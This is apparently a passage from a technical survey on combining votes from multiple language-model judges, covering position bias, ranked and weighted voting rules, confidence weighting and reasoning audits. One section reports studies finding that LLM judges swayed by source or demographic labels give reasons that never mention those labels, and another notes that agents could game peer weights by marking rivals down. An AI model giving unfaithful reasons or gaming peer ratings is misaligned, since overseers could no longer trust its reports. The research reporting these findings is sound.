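Recent studies disagree on how common position bias still is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested as judges. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second of two summaries. The order affected the model's verdict in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a weaker preference for the second summary.

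The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position was from an even split for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, and small, cheap models generally had the most bias. The choice of measure also matters, because a judge that reverses many verdicts would score zero on this measure if half the reversals favoured each position.

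A count of all reversals avoids that problem. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had models compare pairs of Chinese translations of English texts in both orders. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 51.4% of pairs, while the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 18.0% and 13.5%.

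Asking about each pair in both orders may also remove many cycles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the preferences that stayed the same when the order was reversed, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples. Some of its samples were small, however, and finding no cycles among 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. Pokharel's group asked about each pair once, in a random order, so position bias may have caused some of the cycles it found.

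Comparing each pair of answers in both orders takes many requests when a group votes. Four answers form six pairs, so each voter has to make 12 comparisons, and four voters make 48. Four ranked ballots require only four requests, but four answers can appear in 24 orders, which is too many to try. Designers instead give each voter a different random order. This leaves the bias in each ballot but keeps it from always helping the same answer. If four voters each chose whichever answer came first, a shared order would produce a 4-0 win for that answer. If each answer came first for one voter, the count would be 1-1-1-1, and the tie would show that the vote had not identified a best answer.

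### Do ranked ballots improve accuracy?

Wang, Wang and Huang tested ranked ballots in a variant of self-consistency. A model solved each question eight times and ended each solution with a ranking of the possible answers instead of a single answer. They combined the eight rankings by instant runoff, Borda or mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. They tested ten models on six sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the models.

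| Model | Most common single answer | Instant runoff | Borda | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

Ranked ballots helped weaker models by several points and GPT-4 by less than one. The three methods of counting them differed by at most 1.2 points for each of the ten models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ranked ballots reduced ties from 5.1% of questions to between 2.3% and 4.4%, depending on the counting method. Approval voting did about as well as counting single answers.

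Whether the lower rankings caused the gains is less certain. Asking for a ranking changes the prompt and its worked examples, which could also improve the first choices. The researchers checked this by taking the top answer from a single ranked response, and found no consistent improvement. But they ran that check with Llama 3 8B on two datasets where ranked voting had gained less than one point. There is no such check for word unscrambling, where the same model gained 11 points.

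Another of their results suggests that the prompt did matter. On WikiData, one of the two datasets in the check, the ranked methods beat the baseline even when each response listed only one candidate. With one candidate per ballot, all three methods reduce to a plurality count, so the improvement must have come from something other than the counting rule.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) compared more rules in an older study, *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. They surveyed 52 systems in which language models work together. Most of the systems either let one agent decide or used plurality voting, and none used a rule that takes account of lower rankings. The researchers built GEDI, a module that offers several such rules, partly because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The theorem shows that no method of combining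 rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The researchers concluded that designers should have a choice of methods with different flaws.

In tests of the module, ten copies of one model each ranked the options in multiple-choice questions. The study used eight models and three benchmarks to compare six ranked voting rules, including plurality, Borda and instant runoff, with following one ballot picked at random. With GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the random ballot was right 75.6% of the time, plurality 82.5%, and each of the other five rules 81.9%. The best and worst of the six rules were within one percentage point of each other in 20 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs, and the largest gap was 2.3 points.

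Plurality also stayed accurate when the researchers replaced some of the ten voters with agents that voted at random. Most methods kept their accuracy until four voters were random. Borda and ranked pairs, a rule that gives priority to the pairwise results with the widest margins, were better than plurality at ranking wrong options at the bottom, which would help a designer who wants a shortlist.

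Two alternatives to counting rankings did worse. When agents gave each option a score, most models were less accurate than a single random ballot. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 44.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When one more agent read all the ballots and decided, somewhat like the chairman in LLM Council, the same model got 52.8% on those questions, compared with 71.3% for plurality. GPT-4 did nearly as well with this method as with plurality on MMLU (82.1% against 82.5%), so a current model might make a competent chairman, though it would still take more computation than counting the ballots.

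The voters in both studies were copies or repeated samples of one model, and they ranked short final answers. Neither study tested how voting works when different models read and rank each other's full texts.

### When models rank one another's answers

Gao and colleagues studied that situation by having three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, with the names removed and the order randomized. The researchers combined the rankings using several rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. The table gives the average per-question correlation with the leaderboard, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The "best single judge" is whichever of the six models agreed most with the leaderboard on that set of questions.

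| Questions | Best single judge | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.695 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.707 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.621 |
| Creative writing | 0.465 | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.486 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | 0.376 | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.365 |

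Kemeny did better than Borda and Copeland on all six. It beat Borda by 0.025 to 0.08, which is a small lead given how much the correlations varied from question to question. The best single judge was close behind Kemeny and did better on the Chinese exams. But a designer wouldn't know in advance which judge would be best, and the weakest judges had correlations near zero on some sets. As in Tian's experiment, the main advantage of using a group was protection against relying on the wrong model.

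The comparison with people is indirect because the leaderboard ranks the six models once for each subject, and nobody rated these particular answers. If a generally weaker model wrote the best answer to a question, voters who recognised this would lower the correlation. The measure therefore favours rules that reproduce the models' overall rankings over rules that find the best answer to each question.

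Instant runoff appears to do very badly in this study, but its figures look wrong, and the result is no reason to reject the rule. Its average correlation on MMLU is 0.05, while the other rules are all above 0.6. On GSM8K, the paper gives it a lower quartile of 0.143, a median of 0.429, an upper quartile of 0.543, a maximum of 0.734 and an average of 0.569. Numbers with those quartiles and that maximum can't average more than about 0.46, so there may be an error in the program or the table.

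In a separate test with Qwen and DeepSeek models, each model ranked only three of the others, and the combined rankings agreed with the leaderboard about as well as full rankings did. Larger groups could therefore use shorter ballots. When the researchers left out each model's ranking of its own answer, no model's average position under Kemeny changed by more than 0.31 places on three sets of newly written questions.

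Other peer rankings use a Borda count without calling it that. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had five models rank one another's anonymous answers to 25 prompts, repeated the process five times, and averaged the scores for each position. Claude came first with 3.49, where 3 would be average, and Mistral last with 2.33. When every ballot is complete, averaging positions produces the same order as a Borda count, and LLM Council's average positions work the same way.

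### A round-robin vote on translations

Wu and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to choose the translations they submitted to WMT26, an annual machine translation competition. A model translated each text and revised its translation seven times, producing eight candidates. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared every pair in both orders. A candidate gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, and the team submitted the candidate with the highest total. This is a version of Copeland's method that uses 56 verdicts from one judge instead of ballots from several voters.

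The scoring cancels out a pure position bias. If the judge picks the first translation in both orders, each candidate gets one win and one loss from that pair. A judge that always picked the first translation would give all eight candidates a score of zero.

Before the competition, the researchers tested the method on about 200 texts for each of two language pairs, with eight translations of each text that people had already scored. They measured how closely each system's ordering of the translations matched people's, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (the same order for every pair). Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.4 for English to Chinese and 30.6 for English to Russian, while the best conventional program for estimating translation quality scored 5.2 and 8.6. Wu's group attributes the improvement to comparing candidates directly instead of scoring each one separately. But the judges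 were also much more capable models than the scoring programs, and the experiment did not test the same model with both methods.

Even this careful procedure often failed to pick the best candidate. Gemini 3.5 Flash selected the translation that people rated highest for 20.2% of the Chinese texts and 36.0% of the Russian ones, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Some of the eight translations were probably too similar in quality for anyone to rank reliably.

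### How much the counting rule matters

Once voters submit informative ballots, the choice among reasonable counting rules usually makes little difference. The ranked rules scored within about a point of each other in most of the tests with right answers, and no rule was consistently better where the differences were larger. Pokharel and colleagues found the same when they simulated voters ranking 50 items with a known true order. Borda and two more elaborate statistical methods were almost equally accurate. When most voters agree on the best answer, nearly any rule will elect it. The five-voter example produced three different results because its voters were evenly divided.

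The quality of the voters made a larger difference. In the translation test, changing the judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the Chinese score from 10.0 to 22.4 with the same counting method. Combining ballots at all also mattered more than how they were combined. With GPT-4 on MMLU, taking the plurality of ten ballots instead of one random ballot added 6.9 points, while the six counting rules differed by 0.6 points.

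For questions with a definite answer, these results support a plurality count, provided that the designer first merges candidates that give the same answer. For essays and other open-ended texts, the case is stronger for ranked ballots and a rule that uses the full rankings, such as Borda, Copeland or Kemeny. Gao's results slightly favour Kemeny, and its extra computation is trivial for a handful of candidates. The choice of rule is likely to matter most in small groups, where one ballot can decide the result and ties are frequent. A designer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the votes, since choosing it afterwards in the five-voter election would have allowed them to make either A or B the winner.

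## Giving some votes more weight than others

In the tests described so far, better voters improved the result more than a better counting rule did. A weighted vote takes differences in quality between voters into account by adding each voter's weight to the answer they chose. The answer with the highest total wins.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. An agent that is right 90% of the time then votes for A. It would cast this vote with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. The ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is 9, so the vote makes A nine times as likely as B. For an agent with accuracy p, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

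If agents err independently and each has probability p of being right, the ratios p/(1 − p) on each side multiply, and the side with the larger product is more likely to be right. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each agent's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that it is right. No other rule is more accurate under these assumptions, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible set of votes.

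Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in 1982. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving that the best rule is a weighted vote, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman with supplying the formula in 1984.

Suppose one agent has accuracy 0.9 and four have accuracy 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the strong agent has a weight of 2.20 and each weaker agent has a weight of 0.41. The four weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so the strong agent wins even if all four vote against it. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as the strong agent alone.

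With equal votes, the group can be right in two ways. Either the strong agent is right and at least two of the others are too (0.9 × 0.821 = 0.739), or the strong agent is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.475 = 0.048). The total is 0.79, which is 11 percentage points lower than the strong agent's accuracy on its own. A group of independent agents with accuracy 0.6 would need about 40 members to reach 0.90 by equal voting.

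Weighting can also beat the best agent when no single agent dominates. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses an example by Shapley and Grofman in which two agents are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. If the two stronger agents agree, they decide the result. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the three weaker agents decide. The group is right 92.7% of the time with these weights, compared with 87.7% with equal votes.

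An agent with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one with lower accuracy gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. If all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain count is the best rule.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to questions with K options. If an agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its weight is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, the strong agent in the first example has a weight of 3.30 and each weaker agent has 1.50, so three weaker agents that agree can outvote the strong agent unless the fourth sides with it. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options because agents that err independently usually choose different wrong answers. An agent needs an accuracy of about 83.5% to outweigh four agents that are each 60% accurate when there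 are two options, and about 99.3% when there are four.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

The most direct way to set weights is to test the agents on questions with known answers. For a peer vote, the test should measure how often an agent votes for a right answer after reading all the candidates. This rate may differ from how often the agent writes a right answer itself, since the Language Model Council found almost no relationship between performing well and judging consistently. Most of the studies below weight agents' own answers, so their results apply only partly to peer votes.

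Short tests can produce extreme weights. An agent that gets ten out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite log-odds weight. If two such agents disagree, both totals are infinite and cannot be compared, which Berend and Kontorovich count as an error. For small samples, they also analyse a milder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. In the first example, this gives the strong agent 0.4 and the other four 0.1 each, so the strong agent only ties with them combined. The milder weight is safer but can't take full advantage of one very accurate agent.

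*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a trust score that takes into account how short an agent's record is. For high-stakes decisions, it uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy, so ten right answers out of ten give a score of 0.72, while 90 out of 100 give 0.83. The system keeps a separate record for each subject and updates it only when an outside check establishes who was right. Scores also move halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days, so an old record gradually loses its influence.

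*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when a designer has few labelled questions, it is usually better to keep the whole panel and use the labels to correct each judge's scores than to use them to find the best judges and drop the rest.

Weighting votes adds little when the agents are about equally good. In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had nine models from seven companies answer questions from five benchmarks. Weights based on the models' past records raised average accuracy from 87.0% to 87.3%. The largest gain was three more correct answers out of 198, on GPQA-Diamond.

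### Stated confidence

Weighting an agent's votes by its average accuracy gives them the same weight on every question, including those it tends to get wrong. Asking the agent to rate its confidence in each answer could produce a different weight for each question without labelled data.

An early system that did this was ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, built with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The agents then read one another's responses and revised their own for up to three rounds. Because the models nearly always reported high confidence, the researchers converted their scores to more widely spaced weights:

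| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6 to below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

Converting confidence scores into weights matters even if the agents' confidence is accurate. If the raw scores were added up, two agents at 0.6 would outvote one at 0.9, although the log-odds rule favours the one. ReConcile gives each agent at 0.6 a weight of 0.1 and the agent at 0.9 a weight of 0.8, so the agent at 0.9 would beat even four at 0.6, as it would under the log-odds rule.

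On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time. An unweighted vote scored 77.1%, and taking the most confident agent's answer scored 74.7%. These differences amount to only a few questions. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, four other conversion scales scored from 77% to 79%, and using the raw confidence scores gave 78%. The results are therefore weak evidence that weighting helped, and even weaker evidence for this particular scale.

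*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work showing that models' stated confidence is too high across subjects and ways of asking. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that most scores lie between 80% and 100% and are multiples of five. If three agents vote with raw scores in that range, any two that agree will outweigh the third. The weights can then change the outcome only by breaking a three-way tie, a use that a later section covers.

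Overconfidence would do less harm if right answers still received higher scores than wrong ones. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tested this by asking models for the probability that their own answer was right. Right answers received a higher probability than wrong ones in only 47% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance. The study attributes such failures to small models trained by reinforcement learning and run with a lot of randomness, so stronger models may not have the same problem. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of search agents, gives a more general reason for caution. A model assesses its answer in the same context that produced it, so a search result that led it to a wrong answer can also make it confident in that answer.

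Weighting votes by confidence helped in some experiments. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by stated confidence beat a plain count, and confidence scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models trained in three ways, and confidence weighting changed their average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy used only a few distinct confidence values.

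Well-calibrated confidence, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, isn't always a useful voting weight. A model that states 80% on every question and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its vote gets the same weight whether it is right or wrong. *MARGIN* (2026) improves calibration while the system is running. It multiplies a model's stated confidence by a correction factor specific to that model and confidence level, then adds up the corrected scores for each answer. Its theorem is about the correction factor and doesn't show that the resulting vote is more accurate.

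### Agreement with the other voters

Without labelled questions, a designer can estimate accuracy from the votes themselves. The standard method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It assumes that once the right answer to a question is fixed, the voters' answers are independent. The procedure is:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
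2. Treat these guesses as an answer key and record how often each voter gives each answer when the key says A, when it says B, and so on.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, multiplying the likelihoods of all the votes on that question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the key, until they stop changing.

Suppose agents X, Y and Z answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on 60, Z alone disagrees on 30, X alone on five, and Y alone on five. If the majority answer is counted as correct, X and Y are each 95% accurate and Z is 70% accurate. When votes are then weighted by these estimates, X's and Y's votes cancel out on the five questions where X disagrees with the other two, and Z's vote makes the majority's answer 70% likely. X therefore gets 30% credit for each of those questions instead of none. After one update, Z's estimated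 accuracy falls to 67% while X and Y stay near 95%, and further updates barely change these figures.

The same votes could also arise if X and Y had learned the same misconception and Z was right on all 30 questions where it stood alone. If the majority was right on the other 70, Z's true accuracy is 100% and that of X and Y is 65%. The method would still give X and Y more weight, because the votes are the same in both cases. Weighting by agreement therefore favors agents that share errors. Better estimates of accuracy would not fully solve this problem, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that reweighting recovers little when errors are shared, even when the weights are based on the correct answers.

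Dawid and Skene's method also depends on the majority being right most of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, a solution with every "right" and "wrong" swapped would explain the votes equally well, so *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees with the majority. With only two voters, it is hard to tell from their agreement which is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two models, starting it from 400 human labels.

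Dawid and Skene's method needs votes on many questions, so it cannot produce weights for a group's first vote. It needs more votes when there are more possible answers. On a five-point rating scale, each judge has a table of 25 rates, and Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that a few hundred items provide only a few observations per rate. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the scale to describe each judge with five numbers, one for reliability and four for the points at which the judge moves to the next rating. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with human ratings than did scores from the other score-combining methods tested. But AGORA also assumes that judges err independently, so a shared bias can still look like reliability.

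### Weights that agents assign to one another

Agents can also rate one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a group of judges who each weight experts with the log-odds formula, using their own estimates of the experts' accuracy. The method requires judges who can recognise competence.

Language models can identify their more reliable peers to some extent. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models a history of interactions with four peers and tested whether they could pick out the most reliable one. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%, but two small Qwen models succeeded only 40 to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Weak agents are therefore poor at weighting their peers' votes on hard questions, where they most need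 to defer to a better agent.

Other systems turn such assessments into lasting reputations. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent combines its own experience of a peer with reports from others, and gives the reports less weight so that false ones can't easily override its own observations. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, sets an agent's voting weight partly by how much other agents trust it. This trust is based on agreement in past reviews, adjusted for the quality of the outcomes. If the measure of quality is weak, agents with the same misconception can raise one another's reputations. In a peer vote, agents would also be rating their competitors, and each could increase its own share of the total weight by marking the others down.

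### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai and colleagues use the name Optimal Weight for voting with their K-option formula. They give two ways to use it without labelled questions, and both rely on how well one model's answer predicts another's. The theory assumes that each agent does at least as well as guessing, that the order of the options doesn't affect the answers, and that agents make errors independently. They shuffle the options for every question so that each position is equally likely to hold the right answer.

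The first version, OW-L, finds the accuracies that best reproduce how often each pair of agents agrees. On two-option questions, an agent with accuracy 0.9 and one with accuracy 0.6 agree 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while two agents with accuracy 0.6 agree 52% of the time. Comparing these rates can identify the stronger agent, but only with enough data. Over 100 questions, chance alone typically moves an agreement rate by about five points, nearly as much as the six-point difference here.

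The second version, OW-I, first produces an answer key with another rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, and then measures each agent's accuracy against that key. Inverse Surprising Popularity adapts a method that Dražen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017 for human crowds, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. With language models, the predictions come from past answers, which show, for example, how often agent 1 chooses A when agent 2 chooses B. The inverse version predicts each agent's vote from the answers the other agents did not give, whereas the original method would use the answers they gave. It then selects the answer whose actual votes exceed the prediction by the most.

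Ai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-option questions answered by two perfect agents and two that guess. If the perfect agents choose A and the guessers choose B, the vote is tied 2-2. Past answers show that the perfect agents always agree with each other, while every other pair agrees half the time. Under the original method, the expected counts are 2.33 votes for A and 1.67 for B, so B is surprisingly popular and wins. The inverse method swaps these expected counts, so A wins. In this example, the inverse method is right on every question, compared with 87.5% for a plain count with random tie-breaking and 75% for the original method.

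The result depends on why the two agents always agree. If they were copies of a single guesser, the agreement rates would be the same and the rule would still follow them, but it would be right only half the time. The researchers extend their theory to questions of varying difficulty, where all agents err together on the hard ones. The extension still assumes that agents answer each question independently, so it doesn't cover a shared misconception.

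They tested the rules on MMLU, which has four options per question, and on two datasets with two options. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict whether a mother in an Indian health programme will listen to her next recorded message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a group of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. OW-L and OW-I scored the same for this group.

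| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over equal votes are small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the datasets contain between 11,785 and 109,820 questions. On MMLU, OW-L corrected 1,821 of the equal vote's errors and introduced 659 new ones. The best single model was more accurate than OW-L on MMLU, but a designer would need labelled questions to identify it. Weighting also didn't correct most shared errors. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

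Across 48 combinations of group and dataset, OW-L beat equal votes in 47 and OW-I in 46. The largest gain was 14.2 points, on ARMMAN, with a group that combined Phi-4 with three weaker models. OW-L scored 84.30% with this group and with three other groups that contained Phi-4 and GPT-3.5. It had probably given one agent, most likely Phi-4, enough weight to decide every question alone, as in the example of one agent at 0.9 and four at 0.6. OW-I scored 68.5% with Phi-4 and the three weaker models, below the 70.1% for equal votes. The two versions' scores can evidently differ widely when most of the group is weak and the answer key that OW-I relies on is poor, although the researchers describe the versions as performing similarly.

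### Asking the most reliable agents first

Estimates of reliability can also save computation without changing the weight of any vote. Liu and colleagues' system, EMS, asks its most reliable agents first and stops when the remaining ones can no longer change the winner. At that point, the leading answer has more votes than the runner-up and all the remaining agents combined. With nine agents, the system can stop after five if they all agree. If the first five split 4-1, the other four could still elect the runner-up, so the system asks a sixth. If that agent votes for the leading answer, the count is 5-1 with three votes left, and the system stops.

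EMS measures an agent's reliability by how often it agreed with the group's final answer on similar past questions. Like other measures of agreement, this can overrate agents that share an error. The consequences are milder in EMS, where putting the wrong agents first may mean the group needs more votes to finish but doesn't change the winner.

On the five benchmarks, average accuracy was 87.0% with or without early stopping. The average number of agents fell from 9 to 5.84, and tokens per question fell by 44%, from 7,381 to 4,123. Most of the reduction in tokens came from stopping early, since asking agents in random order with the same stopping rule reduced tokens per question to 5,121. The reduction was largest on easy questions. The first five agents settled 90.1% of GSM8K questions but only 33.3% of GPQA-Diamond questions.

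One table in the paper lists seven GPQA-Diamond questions on which stopping early gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. That should be impossible if the system stops only when the winner is certain, and the paper reports the same GPQA-Diamond accuracy for early stopping and the full vote. The table may describe an earlier, looser stopping rule.

The agents in this experiment answered questions independently and did not judge one another's answers. In a peer vote, all agents must write their answers before voting starts, so early stopping would save only the remaining ballots. The stopping rule would also work with weighted votes if it compared total weights instead of vote counts. In the group with one agent at 0.9 and four at 0.6, voting could stop after the strong agent's ballot.

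## What stated reasons and discussion add to a vote

A justified vote comes with a stated reason, for example that answer B converts the units correctly and answer A does not. A weight changes how much a vote counts but doesn't show why the agent cast it.

Designers can use stated reasons in four ways. People can read them afterwards to check how the group reached its decision. The agent that writes the final output can draw on them, as the winner does in Tian's protocol and the chairman in LLM Council. Other agents can read them before voting again and may change their votes. A judge can weigh the reasoning on each side and ignore how many agents support each.

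A record for auditors is accurate only if the stated reason is the actual reason for the vote. For the other uses of stated reasons, it matters more whether the reason is correct. Suppose an agent votes for B because B is longer, but justifies the vote by pointing to a real arithmetic error in A. The record would mislead auditors about why the agent chose B, but the error is still a good reason to reject A.

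### Reasons that leave out what swayed the vote

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether judges mention what changes their verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers added a sentence about each text's origin, such as that it dated from 1950 or 2025, then swapped these labels without changing the texts.

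GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but in 42% when the labels were swapped. Gemini's share fell from 58% to 42%. Gemini also chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time when those labels were swapped. In their explanations, the models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels.

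Some of the other shifts were only three to five points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. Considering a label can also be reasonable, since a 1950 answer to a scientific question may be out of date. But a judge that considers the date should mention it in its reasons. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, so longer explanations might have been more complete.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to labels about an author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Judges again rarely mentioned the labels, even when their verdicts changed sharply. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models occasionally mentioned them. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned them less often but were no less biased.

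If GPT-5's name sways a peer vote, the voters' stated reasons probably won't show it. A better test is to run the same vote with names shown and with names hidden, as Tian's group did. The written reasons are more useful for finding false claims, which a reader can check without knowing the voter's real motive.

### How AgentAuditor compares lines of reasoning

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor for cases in which most agents share an error and a minority has the right answer. It examines the working in the agents' solutions, not reasons attached to ballots. A separate model, the auditor, makes the decisions:

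1. Software splits each solution into short steps, each ideally containing one calculation, fact or inference.
2. It merges the solutions into a tree. If the next step of a solution is close enough in meaning to a step already in the tree at that point, the solution follows the existing branch. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. Wherever the tree forks, the software shows the auditor the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch.
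4. The auditor picks the most reliable branch. It checks facts and arithmetic, logic, the conditions in the question and any added assumptions, and prefers concise reasoning.
5. The auditor follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer.

The system can also keep several branches open, so one early mistake does not eliminate the right answer. If these branches end in different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself and looks for a match. If neither method settles the question, the system returns the answer with the most support.

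In one of the paper's examples, agents work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the friends need three of each. One agent added six and four to get ten slices per friend, even though the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counted the host as a seventh person eating. The three agents' majority vote gave a wrong total.

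The tree places the two mistakes at different forks. At the first fork, the agent that later miscounted the eaters was on the same branch as the agent with the right answer. At the second fork, each was alone on its branch. The wrong answer therefore had a majority in the final count but not at either fork.

The auditor sees how many agents support each branch, but it is instructed to judge branches by their reasoning, not their popularity. To discourage it from following the larger group, the researchers trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches from questions with known answers. The right branch had more support in some pairs and less in others, so the auditor could not identify it from support alone.

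### When the majority is wrong

The table compares AgentAuditor with a plain vote count and with an ordinary judge that reads the complete solutions. All figures are percentages of correct answers. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems. The "majority wrong" columns include only questions that at least one agent answered correctly.

| | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
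|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose a wrong answer on 2.7% of the questions that the majority got right and the correct answer on 65.4% of those that only a minority got right. At those rates, it beats majority voting if there is at least one question that only a minority gets right for every 24 that the majority gets right. The AMC figures are less certain because they may come from very few questions. AgentAuditor's scores match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11, and if those are the actual counts, the ordinary judge was only one question behind on the hard cases.

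In tests with four existing multi-agent systems, AgentAuditor's average accuracy over four benchmarks was about three percentage points higher than that of majority voting. It used 973 tokens per question, while the ordinary judge used 1,762. All the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, the gain was 3 to 4 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but less than one point with Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

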